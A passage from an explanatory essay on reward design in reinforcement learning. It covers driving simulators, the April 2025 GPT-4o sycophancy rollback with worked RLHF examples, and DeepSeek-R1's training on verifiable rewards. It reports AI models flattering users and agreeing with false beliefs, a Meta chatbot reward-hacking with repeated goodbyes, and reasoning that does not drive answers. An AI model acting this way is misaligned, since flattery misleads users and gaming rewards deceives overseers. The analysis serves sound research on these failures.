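| Imitation in a simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
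| RL alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and RL | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combination failed 38% less often than the better imitation method. On the full test set, it failed slightly more often and covered less distance. Reward therefore helped mainly where expert examples were scarce.

The car trained with RL alone had no reward for making progress, so its slowness doesn't show that a fuller reward would fail. When Lu and colleagues added a small progress reward to the combined method, the car covered significantly more ground with no major loss of safety. A large progress reward made its performance worse.

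The simulator also affected the results, because other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and could not react. In a sample of 40 failures of the combined method, 15 were collisions in which a recorded vehicle hit the car after the car had left the expert's path, compared with 6 of 40 for imitation in the simulator. A real driver might have braked. But seven of the combined method's 40 failures came from entering another lane badly. Imitation in the simulator had no such failures in its sample, and the reward had no term for lanes.

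### What deployed systems combine

Waymo's current system still combines RL with other training methods. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that the company adapts for three jobs: a Driver that plans the car's path, a Simulator that generates traffic and sensor data, and a Critic that judges the driving. RL takes place in the Simulator, where the Driver receives rewards and penalties. When the Critic flags poor driving on real trips, Waymo generates a better alternative and trains the Driver on it, which is closer to imitation than to RL.

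According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate onboard system checks every path the Driver proposes against explicit rules, including physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. The Critic also judges legality, along with safety, smoothness and comfort. The law is therefore both one of several factors in judging the driving and a limit that no gain in comfort can offset. In unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, the Driver gets help from a model trained with Google's Gemini, whose general knowledge comes from outside driving.

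Aurora, a self-driving truck company, describes a similar division. It fixes certain rules, such as stopping at red lights, and has the system learn the rest from expert drivers. Aurora's *AI Alignment* describes a system in which one part proposes many possible behaviours and another ranks them.

In its two accounts, Waymo doesn't disclose the terms of the reward or their weights, how much of the Driver's ability comes from RL, or how often the checking system overrides it. Waymo's own figure is a more than ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, but that figure is for the whole system, so it can't show what the reward contributed.

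Official figures would not settle this either. According to Knox and colleagues, in 2021 California required companies to report collisions and how many miles their cars drove between disengagements (occasions when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over). These reports measure how a finished car behaves, but two cars with the same record could have learned in quite different ways.

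Even companies with so much driving data keep rules outside the reward. A large enough penalty could often produce the same behaviour as a rule, but an engineer can check a rule about red lights directly, while checking that a trained network has learned the penalty takes a great many tests.

### Better simulators and learned rewards

Simulators may remove much of the difficulty of learning on real roads. Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in 2025, trains cars by self-play, with each car driving among copies of itself. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that Gigaflow accumulated 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving in ten days. Its cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between collisions or departures from the road, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). That is nearly four times the distance between police-reported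 crashes for American drivers. This result is the best evidence here that reward can teach driving without human examples.

However, the other traffic in that test consisted of copies of the same driver. *TerraZero* (2026) also notes that Gigaflow used only synthetic maps and that all its vehicles handled alike. *What Emerges and What Breaks* tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach but did not match its performance. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained planners for 100 billion steps, using both a simple reward and one with added terms such as comfort. It found that more self-play alone did not prepare them for traffic that followed a different model. It attributes Gigaflow's better results to varying the weights in the reward, which produced cars with many driving styles. On that account, Gigaflow succeeded because it trained with many rewards, as a defender of reward might have proposed for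 the kitchen robot and its water bill.

Learning to plan in a simulator also doesn't teach a model to interpret real images. *DriveZero* (2026) trains one model by RL in simplified simulated worlds and another to interpret real images, then combines them in a camera-based driver. The system can drive in ways that go beyond human demonstrations, but it doesn't learn vision from reward.

More realistic simulators could narrow these gaps. Waymo (2026) introduced one built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge collection of videos. It generates camera and lidar data for events that Waymo's cars may never have encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waabi, another developer, claims a realism score of 99.7% for its simulator, based on how closely a car's driving in simulation matches its driving on real roads. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated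 world* (2026) reports that other companies don't share similar measurements. A high average score could also hide large errors in rare events, which are the main reason to use a simulator. Waymo says that no amount of simulation can replace miles driven without a human driver.

Training in a perfect simulator would still require a reward, which developers can also try to learn from people. Inverse RL infers a reward from expert driving, and preference learning infers one from people's choices between two drives. Aurora's *AI Transparency* presents such methods as part of an approach the company has used on the road for years. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a learned model to reward cars trained by self-play for driving like humans, because cars that only maximise a hand-written reward may behave in ways people can't predict.

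Learned rewards should be particularly useful for comfort and courtesy, which people recognise more easily than they define. Knox and colleagues point out that nobody can fully check a learned reward without already knowing the right one, although comparing a crash with a parked car, as they do, would still expose a bad mistake. Safety is harder to learn from people's choices. Someone who watches two short drives can say which was smoother, but if neither ends in a crash, they learn little about which car would crash once in 20,000 kilometres and which once in 800,000.

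## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user approval as a reward

People judging a chatbot's answer know whether they like it, but often can't tell whether it is true or whether its advice will do them good. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that had added users' approval to the rewards in the model's training. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy.

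### How comparisons become a reward

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers ask people to compare answers. Suppose a user asks about a business plan whose costs exceed its income. Answer A praises the plan, and answer B points out the problem. A person reads both and picks the better one.

To turn many such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a score u and sets the probability of each choice:

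P(A preferred to B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, people pick A half the time. They pick A 73% of the time if it scores 1 higher, and 88% of the time if it scores 2 higher.

A reward model is a neural network that learns these scores. Developers usually start from a language model and replace its final layer so it outputs one number instead of text. Training then reduces −log P for the answer each person chose. If the network scores A one point higher than B, this loss is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when the person chose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. After enough comparisons, the network can also score answers that nobody has compared.

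Developers then train the chatbot by RL, with these scores as its reward. They call the whole procedure RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model is reliable only for answers like those people compared, so developers also penalise the chatbot for drifting from the model it started as. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as

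expected reward − (1/β) × drift

The drift is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. A larger β lets training move the model further from the old one to increase the reward. Under the best policy for this objective, each answer's probability is its old probability times e^(β × reward), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model praises the business plan 30% of the time, and the reward model scores praise 1 point higher than criticism. With β at 1, the trained model praises the plan 54% of the time. This raises the expected reward by 0.24 with a drift penalty of 0.12, whereas praising the plan every time would raise the reward by 0.7 with a penalty of 1.2. With β at 3, the trained model praises the plan 90% of the time. But if the starting model praised the plan only 1% of the time, training with β at 1 would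 raise that to less than 3%, so a biased reward model does the most harm where the starting model often gives either response.

### The update and the rollback

OpenAI first explained the episode in a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded on the night of Sunday 27 April by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

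The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem. Its offline evaluations, which put fixed sets of questions to the model, generally had good results, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. This was only weakly reassuring, because a model trained to win approval should do well in a test of approval. Some expert testers came closest to identifying the problem when they said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

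OpenAI can know what it changed, what it tested and how the model behaved, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. In May, it gave an "early assessment" that changes which had each looked beneficial may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. It believed that these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably contributed. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Training the same update without the thumbs reward would test how much that reward contributed, but neither account reports such an experiment.

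OpenAI was less cautious in its first account, where it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs data there as a normal part of how it teaches its models, but in the May account it called the thumbs reward an addition. It didn't explain how its earlier use of the data had differed.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results were good. It would give hands-on testing more weight, announce even subtle updates and let volunteers try some models early. It also planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting feedback, and to offer several default personalities, because one default could not suit 500 million weekly users.

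### What a vote leaves out

A single reward would have trouble with so many users even if all of them judged answers perfectly. Suppose that 70 of every 100 users slightly prefer a flattering answer and the other 30 badly need a correction:

| Users | Preferred answer | Worth to each | Total worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Flattery | 1 | 70 |
| 30 | Correction | 10 | 300 |

Flattery gets 70% of the votes, although the correction does more than four times as much good. A reward model trained on these votes therefore scores flattery higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 70% chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. RL can then raise the share of flattering answers above 70%. If the starting model flatters half the time and β is 3, the trained model flatters 93% of the time.

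The score difference would still be 0.85 whether the correction were worth 1 or 1,000 to each of the 30 users, because a vote doesn't record how much the voter cares. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of hidden context, anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model can't observe. Here, the hidden context is the user's group. In their example, a chatbot advises school students on applying to college, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college in the United States. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which is a small convenience to most users but a serious loss to the few who need the money.

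Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting score that here is an answer's average chance of beating the others. This ranking sometimes matches the ranking by average benefit, for example when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. But they also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. Suppose, for example, that flattery is worth 1 to each of the 70 users who prefer it. The correction is better overall if it is worth 10 to each of the other 30, and flattery is better if the correction is worth 1 to each, but the users vote the same way in both cases.

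Developers could ask people *how much* better an answer is, and fitting a model to honest ratings would recover the average benefit. But it is hard to get ratings that mean the same thing from person to person. Anyone could exaggerate to gain influence, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The vector reward that Drago and colleagues learn from "incomparable" answers wouldn't help, because each of these users has a clear preference and the users disagree with each other.

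Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that outputs a range of likely scores for each answer instead of one. They trained it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no label showing which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. The better of their two versions, which used a score near the bottom of each answer's range, did so 13% of the time and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. The method can reveal that people disagree about an answer, but their votes don't show who has more at stake.

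Another remedy is to tell the system who the user is, so that the context is no longer hidden. OpenAI's plan for more personalisation is a step towards this. But Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, found that personalisation can increase flattery. They gave 14 models a message containing a claim, with or without a paragraph describing its fictional sender, and counted agreement only where the model should have corrected or questioned the claim. The description raised the rate of such agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else had little effect, so the models seem to have used what they knew about users to agree with them.

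### Combining several signals

No major developer relies on approval alone. OpenAI rewards answers for being correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and for following its Model Spec, a written set of principles for how its models should behave. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April update. A written principle affects training only as far as some reward or example enforces it. That depends partly on how much weight each reward gets, which OpenAI hasn't published.

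Meta has published how much weight it gave user approval in one experiment. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict the chance that a user would give a message from Meta's chatbot a heart emoji. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart. The researchers combined this model with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, each scoring answers to its own set of prompts. They tried three weights for hearts and tested each version with real users.

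| Version | Helpfulness weight | Safety weight | Heart weight | Change in hearts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | n/a |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +9.7% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +28% |

In their summary, Han and colleagues describe the gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but in their comparison both scores fell as the chatbot received more hearts, and helpfulness fell further in the aggressive version. The chatbot also became more bubbly. When training put too much weight on hearts, it began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", a clear case of reward hacking. Users often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, which probably explains why saying goodbye raised the reward.

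The heart model also gave low scores to proper refusals, because few users like being refused. Han and colleagues tried filtering the data, with little success, and relied mainly on the safety reward to compensate. OpenAI believes that one of its own rewards had similarly restrained the side effects of another, and that the April changes disrupted this balance. Adding any reward signal carries this risk, because a weight large enough to prevent flattery today may be too small after the next reward is added.

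Written principles can also introduce flattery when a model does the grading. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rubrics for values such as social harmony, and the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

Shapira and colleagues suggest correcting this more directly by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. In the business-plan example, a penalty of 1 would cancel the advantage of praise and keep praise at the original 30%. They prove that the right penalty prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the result of ordinary training as little as possible. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement, and people often imply their beliefs without stating them. Training against an unreliable detector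 would teach the chatbot to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Where the flattery comes from

Sycophancy was common across leading AI models, not just in one version of GPT-4o. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

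The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer agreement, reward models learn this preference and RL amplifies it. Shapira and colleagues tested part of this explanation. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on these questions, especially when there were more answers to pick from, and less common on the rest.

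The preference data are just as mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in three large datasets. In one, where paid workers chose the more helpful answer, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs, less agreeable in 24.9%, and equally agreeable in the rest. The gap was slightly smaller in votes from an open website, Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 percentage points in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. Much of the preference for agreement concerned claims that deserved agreement. But for false or indefensible claims about morality and relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. How much a reward favours flattery seems to depend heavily on who rates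 the answers and what the answers are about.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question whether preferences are the main source of sycophancy. After each stage of training, they tested whether three small open models gave up correct answers under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, or protected the user's self-image. Before any training on preferences, the models that had learned to imitate good answers already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they would afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In one model, the largest rise in echoing opinions came later, during RL on answers that a program could check.

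This is good evidence that removing preference training would not have made these models frank, but weaker evidence about GPT-4o. The three models learned from fixed sets of comparisons, and none had a reward based on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from its own users. Larger chatbots that had been through preference training also wrote much of the text the small models imitated, so the small models may have learned people's preference for agreement from that text, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that, in all three families, the preferred answers activated the model's internal representation of sycophancy more than the rejected ones did.

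### A bad choice of reward, or the wrong kind of signal

One can read the April episode as an ordinary engineering mistake, in which OpenAI gave a useful signal too much influence. The earlier version of GPT-4o supports this reading, because OpenAI had also trained it with a mixture of rewards and considered its behaviour more balanced. The differences between developers support it too. Without any description of the user, the 14 models in the Meta study agreed inappropriately in 0.18% to 48% of cases, so training chatbots for the public evidently does not have to produce flattery.

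However, none of this shows that user approval kept the better models honest. OpenAI credited its primary reward signal but did not say what that signal measured.

The more pessimistic reading is that no approval signal can represent what users need, and the best evidence for it comes from Cheng and colleagues' experiments. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers made the chatbot flatter some participants and not others. On seven-point scales, the flattered participants rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again, so they would presumably have given it more thumbs-up ratings.

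These are intentions after a single conversation, and some participants may have been in the right. A companion experiment with 804 people used disputes from the Reddit forum, so there was at least a consensus about who was wrong. The effects on both judgements were larger in that experiment.

The participants' wish to return is a problem for OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Meta chose hearts partly because they were associated with loyalty: users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. If flattery brings people back, a reward based on continued use will favour it too. Asking people months later whether the advice had helped would be better, but someone who never apologised to a friend may never find out how the chatbot's support harmed them.

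Approval is still a good guide when people can see the result before they vote. A programmer who gives a thumbs-down because the code doesn't run is accurately reporting that the response didn't meet their need. Approval is a poor guide when the harm comes later or falls on somebody else, such as the friend, who can't rate the response. OpenAI may well have given the thumbs data the wrong weight, but changing the weight could not have added information missing from the data.

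This case is consistent with the reward hypothesis. In the example of the 100 users, a single number does rank the answers correctly, at 300 to 70, but the developer can't obtain that number by counting votes.

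## DeepSeek-R1: learning from right and wrong answers

When a maths problem has a known answer, a program can score a model's attempt by comparing its final answer with the correct one, giving 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* contrasts it with rewards based on readers' preferences, which are subjective.

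In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models trained with verifiable rewards. R1-Zero learned from almost nothing else, and R1 was a more polished version for general use. DeepSeek described both in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and eight months later in a *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

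### How R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network with 671 billion parameters pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the usual step of training the model to imitate worked examples, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

Guo and colleagues prompted the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. They gave equal weight to two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags properly. A correct answer had to match the known result in maths or pass a set of tests in programming. They avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen models exploit them during long training. They also left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically.

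*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this fits the RL loop, though the fit is slightly odd. Each token the model writes is an action, and the model's observation is the question plus everything it has written so far. The reward is typically 0 until the end of the answer, as in chess, and later rewards are usually not discounted.

AlphaZero had a value for every position, but R1-Zero had no equivalent. A network that predicted values would have been about as large as the model itself. It would also have had a difficult job, because a model that is halfway through a wrong argument may still notice the mistake and recover. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question instead:

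advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If only one attempt were right, its advantage would be +2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

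GRPO also limits how fast the model changes. If the limit is 20%, for example, raising a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value brings no more benefit in that update. GRPO penalizes drifting from a reference model too, as in training from human feedback. But DeepSeek replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, so the model could end up far from where it began.

Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero therefore produced about 5.3 million answers.

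### The gain, and what the reward didn't check

DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. The share of problems it solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 of the 30 problems to about 23. The *Nature* paper and the revised preprint give the 77.9% figure, but the first version of the preprint gave 71.0%, which is why some people quote a gain of 55 points instead of 62. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%, and all versions give this figure.

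During training, the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, and at one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often. DeepSeek had not rewarded any of this. Silver and colleagues predicted in 2021 that abilities would develop because they help to earn a reward for something else, and this looks like an example.

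Reinforcement learning alone may not account for the model's reasoning ability. Accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, so some of the late improvement depended on the higher limit. DeepSeek also acknowledges in the preprint's appendix that the base model had already been trained on a large amount of written reasoning, because its pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in that text contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not include these deliberately. The base model may well have been able to check its work already but rarely done so.

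The reward also ignored the reasoning. About a quarter of the reasoning questions in DeepSeek's RL data were multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so a model that guessed could be right up to a quarter of the time, and training would then reinforce the reasoning before the guess even if it was nonsense. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures this problem with two tests. One cuts the reasoning short at various points and checks how much the model's answer changes. If the answer hardly changes, the reasoning had little effect on it. The other gives the reasoning to a second model and checks whether it points clearly to one answer. Rewarding correct answers did not ensure either property, and the researchers then added rewards for both.

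### Why R1 needed examples and more rewards

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek produced R1 by adding four stages of training, and published the model's scores after each. The table shows scores on three tests: AIME, IF-Eval (whether a model follows instructions) and AlpacaEval (an estimate of how often a judge prefers the model's answers).

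| Model | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Base model after a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After about 800,000 more examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, after RL with added preference rewards | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The first examples were mostly R1-Zero's own correct solutions, which people and another DeepSeek model rewrote in a readable, conversational style. A model trained on them followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but was much worse at competition maths. RL then recovered most of the lost maths performance. DeepSeek warns that R1's lifelike way of thinking aloud mainly reflects this engineering and should not be taken as a sign of humanlike intelligence.

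During RL, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. This made the reasoning easier to read but the model slightly less accurate. The last stage added learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 comparisons judged by DeepSeek-V3 rather than by people. DeepSeek used the rewards from these models only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

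R1's final reward was therefore a sum of several rewards. The AlpacaEval score rose by about 25 points twice, once with the first examples and again in the last stage, when DeepSeek added the preference rewards. These additions lowered some other scores. R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science, where R1-Zero had scored 75.8%, and 78.8% on a Chinese maths olympiad, where R1-Zero had scored 88.1%. The additions made almost no difference on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, where ARC Prize, which runs the test, gave R1-Zero 14% and R1 15%. ARC Prize also found little sign of incoherence in R1-Zero's answers to those puzzles.

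R1 is fairly clear evidence against the practical claim that reward alone can produce a deployable system. R1-Zero could solve the problems, but DeepSeek didn't think it was fit for general use.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

If the base model could already solve a problem occasionally, RL may only have taught it to do so reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

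An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters.

| | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 86% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer. But the base model has a 72% chance of solving problem B at least once in 128 attempts, and the trained model never solves it.

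Yue and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which they tested on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On a maths test called Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained version. The researchers also checked how probable the trained models' solutions were under the base models, and concluded that the base models could already have produced them. Training a small model to imitate a stronger one did expand the range of problems it could solve, so the limit seems to come from RL rather than model size.

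A model with 128 attempts can get a numerical answer right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. In one set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Their samples were small, but they saw the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by guessing is nearly impossible.

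A harder objection to this measure is that, with enough attempts, even a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write a correct proof, as Yue and colleagues concede. They answer that their base models succeeded within about a thousand attempts, which is a realistic number. Still, an untrained AlphaZero could in principle have played a brilliant game by picking random moves, and we wouldn't describe its training as making better use of an ability it already had. So whether an ability counts as new depends partly on how rare we require success to have been before training.

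The distinction is also less clear when a problem takes many steps. If a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem in about 0.1% of attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it succeeds about 35% of the time, even though the base model could already do each step half the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument, and reports that training on small tasks the model can already solve lets it build longer chains of reasoning that were absent from the base model.

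The best-known experimental reply is *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on maths, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some maths tests, where the starting model was already strong, the range of problems the model could solve stayed the same or shrank after training, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

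*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary training tends to get stuck. A model needs to learn from problems just beyond its ability, but if every attempt fails, as with the lock with twenty switches, there is no success to reinforce. Something outside the reward has to make a first success possible, such as a series of problems that get gradually harder, which lets the model earn rewards before it can solve the hardest ones.

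The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. RL on a fixed set of problems mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, but it can teach the model to solve new ones if easier problems lead up to them. The experiments used fairly small models and much less training than the leading laboratories can do, so they don't establish where the limit is for the largest systems.

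### When random rewards work

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with several kinds of reward and tested it on 500 maths problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, but even rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4.

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement had to come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues traced much of it to Qwen's tendency to solve problems by writing out short computer programs. Qwen could not run the programs, but its answers were more accurate when it wrote them. During training it wrote them much more often, even when the rewards were random.

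Random rewards favour a good habit no more often than a bad one, but training on them still tends to strengthen whatever the model already does most. Shao and colleagues attribute this bias to the limit on how much each update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 5% can rise only to 6%, while a token at 90% is never held back, because its limit would be 108%. For Qwen, the strengthened habit happened to be useful. The same rewards did little for models from the Llama and OLMo families, or made them worse.

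Correct rewards still gave the largest gain, but these results mean that an improvement after RL is weak evidence that the model learned from the reward's content, at least when the experiment uses a Qwen model and has no random-reward run for comparison. Many of the models that Yue and colleagues tested were also from the Qwen family. R1-Zero had a different base model and a much larger gain. Training that base model with random rewards would be the best way to find out how much of the gain depended on rewarding right answers.

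### How much one result can tell a model

Even a correct reward contains very little information. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information in learning whether it succeeded is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

measured in bits. At a 50% success rate this is exactly 1 bit, the most that a pass-or-fail result can carry. At 25% it is 0.81 bits. At 0.1% it is about 0.01 bits, because the model nearly always fails and another failure is no surprise.

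Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared this with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining. In RL, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens to get a single bit, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, the figure is a hundred times lower. R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers, at no more than 1 bit each, supplied less than 0.7 megabytes of information about correctness. Its pretraining, at 3 bits per token, supplied about 5.5 terabytes, or about 8 million times as much.

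Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar complaint in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he compared RL to sucking supervision through a straw. He also objected that RL uses the final result to judge every step of the solution. If a model tries several wrong approaches before reaching the right answer, training makes those wrong approaches more likely too.

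Comparing attempts partly addresses Karpathy's second point. In the earlier example of eight attempts, the two right answers had advantages of +1.73 each and the six wrong ones −0.58 each. If a useless detour appears in one right answer and three wrong ones, its advantages add up to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about 0. A useful step that appears in both right answers and one wrong one totals about +2.9. Over many questions, the detours tend to cancel out and the useful steps don't. But this takes a lot of attempts, which is largely what Karpathy was objecting to.

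Ord partly answers his own argument by pointing out that some bits are more valuable than others. It is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded, while much of what a model learns in pretraining is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. A model that already has many ways of approaching a problem may need only a few bits to learn which ones work. Suppose it has a thousand habits and needs 1 bit about each to decide whether to keep it. At a 25% success rate, about 1,230 results could in principle provide those 1,000 bits, though real training would extract the information far less efficiently.

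The lock with twenty switches has the opposite problem. Finding the right setting takes only 20 bits, but each random try supplies about 0.00002 bits, so it takes roughly a million tries. The two cases differ in their starting success rate, which pretraining raises.

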